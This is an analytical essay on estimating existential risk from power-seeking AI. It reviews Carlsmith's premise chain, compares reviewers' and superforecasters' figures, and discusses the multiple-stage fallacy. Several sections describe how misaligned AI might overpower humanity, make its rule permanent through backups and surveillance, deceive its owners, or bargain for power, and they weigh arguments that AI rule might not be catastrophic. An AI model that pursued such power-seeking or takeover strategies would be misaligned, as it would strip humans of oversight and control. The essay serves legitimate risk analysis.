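| Humans can't control these goals well enough to protect human flourishing | True of some systems |
| The goals give the systems reasons to seek power | True of some systems |
| Some goal-driven systems are much more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks | Partly settled, because APS systems beat the best humans at some tasks |
| Goal-driven systems outnumber humans | Open |
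| Humans voluntarily give them substantial power | Partly settled, because people have deployed them |
| The Goldilocks zone exists | Open |
| Force works better than peaceful cooperation for using human labour and preventing human threats | Open |
| The systems seek power in ways that disempower others | Partly settled by $1 trillion of damage |

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims doesn't give the risk of radical disempowerment. Bales says that disempowerment doesn't require all of them, and that it wouldn't be certain even if all of them were true. If each claim had an 80% probability, multiplying would give 11%, which is far too low for somebody who expects AI systems simply to take everyone's resources.

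Broad goals matter especially for permanence. A system with a narrow goal might achieve it and have no further reason to hold power, while one with plans for the next million years has a reason to keep it. Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than humans and pursue power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect. But Bales considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical about an AI takeover.

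### Losing influence, losing control of your life and dying out

Barnett complained to Dung that "disempowerment" covers both living well on a tiny share of the world's income and living under permanent oppression. *Levels of Doom*, a short forum post, similarly says that some people take the word to imply extinction, while others picture a fairly good place to live, partly because many people already feel both powerless and all right.

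| Future | Influence over civilisation | Control over their own lives | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live well on less than 1% of the world's income | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Humans keep the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy | Lost beyond the Earth | Kept | Yes |
| AI systems keep humans poor and oppressed | Lost | Lost | Yes |
| Humans die out | Lost | Lost | No |

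Suppose someone thinks that AI systems that overpower humanity will stay in power permanently, with a 50% chance that humans live comfortably, a 30% chance that they are oppressed and a 20% chance that they go extinct. Their probability of permanent disempowerment, given overpowering, is 100% if losing influence is enough to count, 50% if people must also lose control of their lives, and 20% if only extinction counts.

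Bales, who gives the galaxy example, suggests it could happen because the AI systems care about humans a little, or because humans have weapons that could survive an attack and deter the systems from taking the Earth. Bales doesn't settle whether this future counts as disempowerment, because the word becomes more reasonable the more undesirable the arrangement seems. So a value judgement can affect estimates for Carlsmith's premise 5, even though it is supposed to enter only at premise 6. Someone who thinks one planet is enough may say that humans were never disempowered, and then has no reason to lower their estimate for premise 6.

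These outcomes also differ in how easily humans could reverse them. Comfortable people may keep enough wealth and education to organise a recovery but see little reason to try, while oppressed people have strong reasons to try but few resources.

### How humans might regain or keep some power

Humans would have the best chance of recovery while the AI systems still needed them. If power stations, mines and chip factories depend on human workers, the workers can strike or sabotage the equipment, and a government or army that survives the takeover can help them act together. Carlsmith mentions shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers as a more drastic way to remove an AI that has made too many copies of itself. People would hesitate to do that while they still ran a rich, computerised world, and although they might be more willing after a takeover, they would find it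 harder to get at the computers.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) suggests that humans could beat a rogue AI by sending the US Navy to intercept shipments of computing hardware and firing missiles at its data centres. Carlsmith replies that an AI might not need much computing power after training, and might hide or defend what it had. The plan is also much better for preventing a takeover than for reversing one, since it requires humans to command the navy.

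Conflict among AI systems might give humans another opportunity. Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check, and expects the same of AI. China and Amazon are both powerful and, in Aschenbrenner's view, misaligned with humanity, but neither has taken over the world. In reply, Carlsmith imagines several very powerful systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They hold each other in check, but humans can't compete with any of them, and the future is devoted to getting clicks. Similarly, chimpanzees haven't regained much territory from wars between humans. Conflict would help people if one side needed them as allies, which again depends on whether they have something to offer.

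Humans and AI systems might also agree to share power. Carlsmith expects complicated bargaining between humans and misaligned systems that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, and finds this reassuring. He thinks humans might accept a compromise if they can't remove the systems, or if removing them would do too much harm, perhaps because the systems control weapons that would make a long war extremely destructive. If the two sides reach an agreement before humans lose control, overpowering hasn't happened, so the agreement should lower the probability of overpowering rather than the probability of permanence.

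Barnett thinks agreements are likely because war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, even between parties with completely different goals. He says that most people, when asked whether genetically engineered humans would try to disempower everyone else, predict trade and compromise. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that economists haven't settled what causes wars, and gave an example in which the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning while humans think they have a 50% chance.

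If the winner of a war takes everything, each side will refuse a deal that gives it less than it expects from fighting. The AI side wants at least 99% of the world's resources, minus its expected war losses, and humans want at least 50%, minus theirs. Before losses are subtracted, these demands add up to 149%, so the two sides can reach a deal only if their expected losses total at least 49% of the world's resources.

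If humans accept that the AI side has a 99% chance of winning, a deal becomes much easier to reach, but it won't be generous to them. An AI side that expects to lose 4% of the total by fighting a war will accept no less than 95%, which leaves humans with 5% at most. A deal can therefore prevent a war and still leave humans disempowered. Barnett might not mind this, since he thinks people could live well on less.

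The deal also has to last. Carlsmith doubts that sharing power with ambitious systems would be stable, because if the AI side's chance of winning rises from 60% to 99% after signing, it has a reason to renegotiate. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, in which Barnett argues for giving AI systems legal rights, offers part of an answer. Systems with no legal protection from their owners have reasons to deceive them and perhaps to strike first, and legal rights would weaken those reasons. As AI systems grew stronger, humans would come to depend on the same laws, so they would need the strongest systems to keep respecting those laws.

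### Why a takeover might last

Human dictatorships often end because the dictator dies, the heirs quarrel or the soldiers change sides. An AI could avoid some of these problems by keeping backups in many places and replacing a damaged copy with an identical one. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI that can do everything people can would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and that institutions run by such AI could then pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This is largely because of error correction, in which a computer compares many copies of the same data and repairs any that have changed.

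This conclusion is about what is possible, and a real takeover might be much messier. The systems in charge could have conflicting goals, or build more capable successors that don't share their goals. An AI that gained power because humans failed to give it the right objectives would have to avoid making the same mistake with its own successors. But humans don't necessarily benefit if it fails. AI rulers could replace one another every ten years while each keeps humans out of power, so permanent disempowerment doesn't require any particular AI to stay in power.

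Humans could also use some of the ways to make power last. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists several, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. The longer paper it summarises, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, estimates that the range of possible values for the future will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. That estimate would include a human dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for ever, but a chain about misaligned power-seeking should not.

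In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever", arguing that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair point about stability, but it hardly affects the probability of permanent disempowerment, because humans would be out of power all that time and the aliens probably wouldn't give Earth back to them.

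Control of industry would weaken humans much sooner. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them as workers and soldiers. He says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Once AI can produce goods and fight wars, people can no longer threaten anyone by going on strike. In the formula above, automation makes h fall from year to year.

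Extinction would leave humanity with no power at all. Bales points out that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely even if the AI systems don't want to kill anybody, because humans currently make many of the important decisions and mostly want humanity to survive. AI systems that ruled without caring whether humans survived might let the air or the climate become unsuitable for people, because their machines wouldn't need the same conditions.

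### What it takes to hold on to power

An AI needs more abilities to keep the world than to seize it. It might win by hacking, persuasion or a biological weapon, and then find that it can't repair a power station. To stay in control of a living human population, it needs

- energy, factories and spare parts, either without human workers or with workers it can reliably control;
- enough surveillance or force to stop people from building weapons or new AI systems to use against it;
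- some way to prevent its copies, allies and successors from giving power back to humans;
- enough spare capacity to survive accidents and natural disasters.

An APS system might not have the abilities it needs to keep power, since its only advanced skill might be hacking. An AI that kills everybody wouldn't need them, because the loss of human power would be permanent even if the AI broke down a month later for lack of spare parts.

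A patient system would probably try to acquire these abilities before making its move, whereas a desperate one might not be able to wait. The probability of permanence therefore depends on which kind of system usually wins. Suppose 70% of successful takeovers are by systems that can manage without humans, and these have a 95% chance of lasting. The other 30% are by systems that still need human labour and have a 40% chance. The overall probability of permanence is

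0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 78.5%

If Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 already includes this doubt about permanence, the implied probability of overpowering is about 51%. But his reasons suggest that the 40% estimates overpowering alone. In that case, premise 5 should be about 31%, and the total for all six premises falls from 5.1% to 4.0%.

### Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Even if AI systems took over permanently, someone who knew every fact about their rule could still doubt that it was an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be such a catastrophe, a probability of 95%, but admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, later put it at about 40%.

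When judging how much value a takeover would destroy, Carlsmith considers only the ways civilisation could *realistically* develop. This restriction matters because the AI systems might still be able to create a wonderful future after a takeover if they wanted to. Carlsmith compares that possibility to jumping out of a window, which he is able to do but which nobody should plan around.

Carlsmith's estimate mainly reflects his doubt that intelligence alone will make AI systems want good things. An AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter, or decide to reduce poverty instead, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good". Intelligent agents might converge on some kinds of cooperation because it benefits them, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much stronger than people. He also mentions more hopeful possibilities,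 such as the systems being happy or having goals that partly overlap with ours.

Aschenbrenner thinks 95% is much too high. He argues that people would try very hard to stop an AI with terrible goals and would probably succeed, so the systems that do take over will mostly be ones that nobody minded enough to fight. He imagines an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, and perhaps neglects opera. He thinks this would be more like your least favourite political party winning an election than the Nazis conquering the world. Carlsmith disagrees because he thinks resistance is much harder. He expects that in most cases satisfying the first five premises, people badly wanted to stop the takeover and couldn't.

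The ease of resistance affects both premises. Suppose half of all power-seeking systems have slightly wrong goals and the other half have badly wrong goals, and that the chance of their permanent rule being a catastrophe is 20% for the first group and 95% for the second.

| | Resistance is hard | Resistance is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly misaligned systems take over permanently | 60% | 40% |
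| Badly misaligned systems take over permanently | 60% | 10% |
| Permanent takeover overall | 60% | 25% |
| Catastrophe, given a permanent takeover | 57.5% | 35% |
| Permanent takeover that is a catastrophe | 34.5% | 8.75% |

People resist badly misaligned systems harder, so when resistance is easier, takeovers are rarer and also milder on average. A reader who lowers the probability of premise 5 for this reason but leaves premise 6 at 57.5% gets a total of about 14% instead of 8.75%.

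Aschenbrenner's other reason is that the AI systems might have better values than we do. Evolution is a simple, stupid process that produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so perhaps training will too. Aschenbrenner would halve the probability of catastrophe for this reason. Carlsmith doesn't believe that training a system to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality, and he thinks that what is right for us to pursue depends closely on what we happen to care about. He grants that someone who is pessimistic enough about humanity's own future will see less to lose. Halving premise 6, from 95% to 47.5%, would cut Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 2.6%.

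Some people argue that a future run by AI could be good even for those who lose power in it. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett points to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Hardly anybody regrets this, and individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the economy grew. Barnett argues that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could also be good from an impartial perspective. The comparison is reassuring about relative decline, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, who, unlike AIs, needed the same food and air. Barnett's argument also concerns a lawful, peaceful process that might not involve misaligned power-seeking, so someone who accepts it could still put the probability that a violent takeover would be catastrophic at 95%.

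Carlsmith agrees with part of this. He thinks that sophisticated AI systems may matter morally and may eventually have legitimate claims to political rights, and he denies that humans have a deep right to rule over them. He objects to losing control before we understand the choice. Bales adds that the answer may depend on when we ask. If a society already contains vast numbers of AI systems that matter morally, it may be just for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that we should set out to create that society.

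Carlsmith's six-premise chain makes this disagreement visible by separating the chance that humans permanently lose power from the moral judgement that this would be a catastrophe. His three-premise version combines the two in its last premise, that misaligned systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", which he gives 20%. A reader could agree with that number by putting the chance of permanent disempowerment at 25% and the chance that it would be a catastrophe at 80%. Another could reverse the two probabilities and also get 20%, despite expecting humans to lose power permanently and doubting that this would be a catastrophe.

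## What happened when people estimated the risk both ways

Researchers could test whether splitting a risk chain changes the total by giving half of a large group a split chain and the other half a folded one, then comparing the answers. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have done this for AI risk. The closest evidence comes from two people who worked through Carlsmith's argument in both forms, and from about thirty others who gave probabilities for his premises and a total that didn't have to equal the product of those probabilities.

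### Carlsmith's long and short versions

Carlsmith wrote his three-premise version partly to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer. The table groups his six premises to match those three.

| | Six premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives to build them, and difficulty of alignment | 80% × 40% = 32% | 35% (difficulty only) |
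| High-impact power-seeking, permanent disempowerment and catastrophe | 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7% | 20% |
| Total | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The 24.7% and the 20% cover the same events but start from different assumptions. The short version has no premise about incentives, so its last two figures also cover futures in which nobody has a strong reason to build APS systems. Carlsmith therefore lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35%, since a flawed system is less likely to look attractive to deploy when there is little to gain from it. If 32 of those 35 percentage points come from futures with strong incentives, the other 3 come from the 20% of futures without them. The alignment premise would then be 15% in those futures, which seems reasonable.

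The 20% for the last step is slightly too low to be consistent with the longer version. Any future that makes all six premises true also makes all three true, so the short version's total should be at least as high as the longer version's, but it is lower. To fix this, the 20% would have to be at least 22.6%, even if no catastrophe happened without strong incentives. The discrepancy is tiny, and Carlsmith rounds both totals to about 5%.

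The lower figure isn't evidence that folding reduces an estimate. Carlsmith tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, and he doubts this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He did find the cross-checking somewhat helpful, and it can expose slips like this one.

### Soares's two totals

Soares gave higher numbers and found a bigger difference. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he first estimated the three-premise version and got 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, and when he estimated it, he got about 69%.

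| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 85% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | Not included | 100% |
| Difficulty of alignment | 95% | 90% |
| High-impact power-seeking, permanent disempowerment and catastrophe | 95% | 95% × 95% × 100% = 90% |
| Total | 77% | 69% |

Soares's total fell by a tenth, but only half of that fall comes from splitting the takeover part. The rest comes from the alignment premise, which he lowered from 95% to 90%. Those two figures should have been equal, because he gave incentives 100% and so both are estimates under the same assumptions. He chose his numbers off the cuff and to the nearest 5%, so a 5-point difference isn't surprising.

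Rounding might explain the takeover part too. Two equal steps need about 97.5% each to multiply to 95%, and 97.5% isn't a multiple of 5%. He could have kept the 95% by giving one step 100% and the other 95%. He gave 100% for incentives and catastrophe, but he apparently didn't want to do so here.

Soares thinks even 77% is too low, because some catastrophes would not fit the premises and because his later probabilities would probably rise if he thought about them longer. His experiment is weak evidence that splitting lowers totals, since it involved one person who expected that result. Splitting also moved his figure for the last three premises by only 5 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are at least 65 points apart in either version. They differ largely because Soares thinks few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage and still lose.

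### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers to read Carlsmith's report and give a rough probability for each premise. According to the form that Aschenbrenner filled in, if you would rather bet $10,000 on a ten-sided die showing a 1 than on some event happening, you think the event is less than 10% likely.

Twelve people's numbers are public. They come from four philosophers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace), four people who study or forecast AI (Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda), Aschenbrenner, Soares and two anonymous reviewers. The table gives their figures for the last three premises, the product of those figures, and the total each reviewer gave for the whole argument.

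| | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Permanent disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product of 4–6 | Total for the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% | 65% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | No figure | At most 71% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 30% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% | 12% |
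| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 40% | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 6.3% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

Anonymous 2 may have misunderstood premise 6.

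The reviewers weren't a random sample, and they had seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Four of them gave the incentives premise exactly his 80%. One of the four, Aschenbrenner, explained, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me", and he matched Carlsmith on three of the six premises overall. Opinions may therefore vary even more than the table shows.

Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 both end up at about 6% for the last three premises, but they expect very different futures. Assuming the first three premises are true, their figures imply these probabilities:

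| | Aschenbrenner | Anonymous 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays below $1 trillion | 35% | 90% |
| At least $1 trillion, but no permanent disempowerment | 52% | 1% |
| Permanent disempowerment that isn't a catastrophe | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Existential catastrophe | 6.5% | 6.3% |

Aschenbrenner expects enormous failures that people then bring under control. He thinks a full takeover would require either a sudden jump in ability or years of deception by many systems at once, including those running opposing armies. He also thinks modern societies are, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. For instance, regulators halted the use of a Covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects, and no country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster. Carlsmith grants that this caution might help but suspects, like Soares, that few AIs would be frightening enough to halt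 a whole industry yet still fail to take over.

Reviewer Anonymous 1 expects warning shots to lead to corrections long before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, but thinks that if it does reach that level, humanity has almost certainly lost.

If the form had asked only for the combined probability of catastrophe, Aschenbrenner (6.5%) and Anonymous 1 (6.3%) would have seemed to agree. But if a trillion-dollar failure happened, Aschenbrenner's probability would rise to 10% and Anonymous 1's to 63%. They would also disagree about how to prepare. Work on containing huge failures looks valuable if Aschenbrenner is right, but by Anonymous 1's figures there is almost nothing to contain, so nearly all the benefit comes from preventing the first failure.

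The totals in the last column didn't have to equal the product of the six premises, though most do, allowing for rounding. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but the total is 65%. Kokotajlo worried that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low, so the extra 21 percentage points may be a deliberate correction. They may also include catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six-premise argument and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

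To combine several reviewers' views, it is better to multiply each reviewer's probabilities first and then average the products. If you think Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner are equally likely to be right, your combined estimate is the average of 84% and 6.5%, or about 45%. Averaging their figures for each premise first gives 77.5%, 57.5% and 74%, which multiply to only 33%. That method leaves out the evidence that a trillion-dollar failure, and then a takeover, would provide for Kokotajlo's view.

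### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later supported a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one of them did this individually in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join in. It collected final answers in May 2023.

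| | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
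| Median of the forecasters' own totals | | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were about twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about the first three premises, with estimates that multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 24.7%. With his estimates for those three, their total would have been about 10%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards them because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on premise 6, which he sees as mostly a matter of ethics.

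The May totals look like a clear case of splitting making an estimate too low, because the product is 0.2% and the forecasters' overall median is 1%. But in September the product was three times higher than the overall median, and five times lower eight months later. Neither comparison shows that anyone made a mistake, because the product of several medians usually isn't the median of the products. Take three forecasters and two premises:

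| | Premise A | Premise B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

All three multiplied correctly, yet the medians for the two premises multiply to 1% while the median total is 9%.

It is more useful to compare each person's total with the product of their own figures. In September, 13 of the 21 gave totals that matched their products apart from rounding, so they had probably just multiplied. Four others gave clearly different totals:

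| | Product of the six figures | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Another forecaster, whose figures multiply to 0.0002%, gave the total as "20% or around 0%". The last three forecasters gave incomplete or imprecise answers, or answered under two definitions, so their totals are hard to compare.

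Three of the four gave totals higher than the product of their premises, as critics of splitting would expect. But the two big gaps may come from misreading the questions. The total for a chain can't be higher than the lowest probability given to any of its premises. AI expert 9 gave premise 6 only 10%, so a total of 15% is impossible unless it includes catastrophes outside the argument or the expert understood premise 6 differently. Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether their products differed from the estimates they would have given without multiplying. That is the right question, but people who have just calculated a product may find it hard to say what they would have estimated otherwise.

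The superforecasters also gave a median estimate of 6% that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of losing control of it. This 6% isn't directly comparable to their 1% because it assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, to which they gave only a 40% chance. (They gave APS systems 80%, since the definitions differ.) Multiplying 40% by 6% gives about 2.4% for AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200. The remaining difference from 1% could easily come from the extra 130 years, or from losses of control that don't involve a trillion dollars of damage first.

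The wording of a question can make a much bigger difference than this. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. When the question covered the next thousand years and also counted major declines in population or very low self-reported well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics' median was 250 times higher on this broader question, even though neither question split the risk into stages or combined stages into one.

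### The charge that splitting lowers the total

Soares blames Carlsmith's low total on the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake Yudkowsky saw in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so n premises push the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worries that his estimate mostly reflects the method.

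Carlsmith's individual numbers don't look like the product of a simple habit of giving premises similar probabilities however many there are. His typical probability (the geometric mean) is 61% in the six-premise version and 36% in the three-premise one. If he had stayed near 61% for three premises, the short version would have given a total of about 23%. This doesn't rule out the habit, though, because he adjusted the versions to fit each other. The habit could have produced the six-premise total, which he could then have carried over to the short version.

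He also restated the argument in a positive form, estimating the probability that each thing would *not* happen, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He did this because people may think it is virtuous to be sceptical and give a low probability to any claim they are shown. Soares replies that this doesn't address his complaint. In the positive form, humanity is safe if any one of the six statements is true, so someone who gives each of them 50% gets a 63 in 64 chance of safety.

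Soares wants survival to be broken into a chain of conditions. He suggests that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. These aren't his real numbers, but they show how the same moderate uncertainty can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into a chain of conditions.

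Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. A competent research community might cope with a hard problem, or a less competent one might solve an easy problem quickly. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition was missing, its overall chance would be 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or about 61%. A chain of conditions for survival can therefore leave out other ways to survive, just as a chain for catastrophe can leave out other ways it could happen.

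His broader reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, for example, should be treated as several separate events. He thinks an argument should be split only where separate things must happen. The argument about AI has at least two parts, because AI has to arrive and everybody then has to die as a result. He considers three premises close to the minimum, so he doesn't accept that the short version stretches the argument artificially. According to a summary of Soares's reply, Soares agrees that some arguments depend on many things happening, but thinks survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right.

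Soares and Carlsmith agree more about correlation. Soares argues that if the future passes through the first few stages someone named in advance, that person probably understood something about how events would unfold, so the later probabilities should become extreme. Carlsmith accepts this and suggests making the common cause of the stages a premise. For the Trump forecast, you could ask whether Trump is a really effective campaigner, then estimate his chances in each case. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates include very fast progress, a generally incompetent civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. The last of these leads him to offer an alternative argument with two steps, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that the pessimists at Yudkowsky's institute are right about what happens next.

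Carlsmith is less worried about missing routes to catastrophe. He thinks almost any power-seeking catastrophe would include trillion-dollar damage, disempowerment and a bad outcome, so the main gaps are cases without strong incentives or cases where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. He doesn't believe such cases account for anywhere near half of the risk, and even if they did, his total would only double.

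Lifland's objection is instead that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would succeed. Readers can then forget how many developers have to avoid deploying an AI that takes over. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of avoiding this, the chance that all ten do is 35%. Some premises may therefore deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give because they sound overconfident. Lifland suggests asking how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will ever deploy such an AI, much as players of a strategy board game often think about positions from which they would be confident of winning.

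Carlsmith agrees that such a state is important and that the report could have emphasised it more. But he thinks estimating the chance of a really good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI that works as intended. Lifland answers that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. This seems right, and it doesn't require forecasting how good the future will be. Lifland's point also applies to folded chains, because someone who gives a single probability of takeover can forget the tenth developer just as easily.

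### If the first two premises are certain

A commenter on the forum post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* called Carlsmith's 5% estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, saying it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that the 80% is for the narrower claim that there will be *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, and the critic accepted the correction. In any case, raising the 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

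Someone who thinks that APS systems are already feasible and that companies have every reason to build them can set both of the first two premises to 100%. Carlsmith's total is then 40% × 24.7%, or about 10%. The same change affects some of the others much more:

| | 3. Difficulty of alignment | Product of 4–6 | Product of all six | Product if 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 84% | 44% | 63% |
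| Lifland | 75% | 68% | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 70% | 40% | 9% | 28% |
| Wallace | 30% | At most 71% | At most 2% | At most 21% |
| *Carlsmith* | 40% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 6.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 58% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Wallace's product rises the most because Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Wallace's total is as low as 2% mostly because Wallace expects AI to develop slowly. If such systems exist and the alignment premise is true, Wallace may be more pessimistic than Lifland about what follows, depending on the missing figure for premise 6.

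Even when the first two premises are agreed on, the products still range from 0.3% to 63%. The alignment figures in this table differ by a factor of less than three, while the figures for the last three premises differ by a factor of more than 150. Most of the disagreement is therefore about takeover and whether its outcome would be catastrophic. Thorstad is the main exception among the reviewers, giving the alignment premise only 0.1%.

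The 10% is also just arithmetic, and Carlsmith might not give that answer himself. His estimates for the later premises assume only that APS systems become feasible by 2070, so they average over early and late arrivals. One reason he puts alignment difficulty no higher than 40% is that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive early, researchers have had less time to solve the problem, and more years remain before 2070 for something to go wrong. Soares would accordingly give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But an early arrival could also help if the first systems are weak enough for people to learn from their failures. If premise 1 is changed to 100% because the systems are already here, the estimates for premises 3, 4 and 5 may need to change too.

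## Choosing to split or fold, with a worked example

The strength of the first dangerous AI systems affects whether they seek power, whether they overpower humans and whether humans ever recover. Few risk chains include a separate probability for that strength, so people can change their assumption about it partway through an estimate without noticing. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

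### An invented case

Suppose misaligned systems are in use, and there is a 30% chance that AI is strong enough to dominate the world. The three events of the takeover part have the following probabilities, each assuming that the events above it have happened:

| | Strong AI (30%) | Weaker AI (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems seek power | 90% | 50% |
| They overpower humanity | 90% | 5% |
| The loss of power is permanent | 95% | 40% |
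| All three | 77% | 1% |

Stronger systems seek power more often because more of their opportunities are worth the risk. They are also more likely to keep the power they gain, since weaker systems may still need human workers to run the power stations.

The correct total is the average of the two columns, weighted by how likely each kind of AI is:

0.3 × 76.95% + 0.7 × 1% = 23.8%

To find the correct split, imagine 100,000 equally likely futures in which misaligned systems are in use:

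| | Strong AI | Weaker AI | All futures | Share with strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems are in use | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 30% |
| They seek power | 27,000 | 35,000 | 62,000 | 44% |
| They overpower humanity | 24,300 | 1,750 | 26,050 | 93% |
| The loss is permanent | 23,085 | 700 | 23,785 | 97% |

Dividing each figure for all futures by the one above it gives 62%, 42% and 91%, which multiply to 23.8% before rounding.

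The last column shows why the later probabilities are so high. An attempt is only modest evidence that AI is strong, because half of the weaker systems try too, but a successful attempt is very good evidence, because weaker systems hardly ever win. The estimate of permanence covers only worlds where humanity has just lost, and the AI is strong in 93% of those.

### Two mistakes with the same cause

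Someone who splits the takeover part but doesn't update on the earlier steps keeps assuming a 30% chance of strong AI. Their figure for power-seeking, 62%, will be right. For overpowering, they will average 90% and 5% using the original weights and get 30.5%. The same method will give them 56.5% for permanence. The product is 10.7%, less than half the correct total. This is the mistake behind the multiple-stage fallacy, and it is easy to miss because each figure looks sensible. For example, 30.5% would be the right chance of success if an experimenter chose a future at random and made its AI attack.

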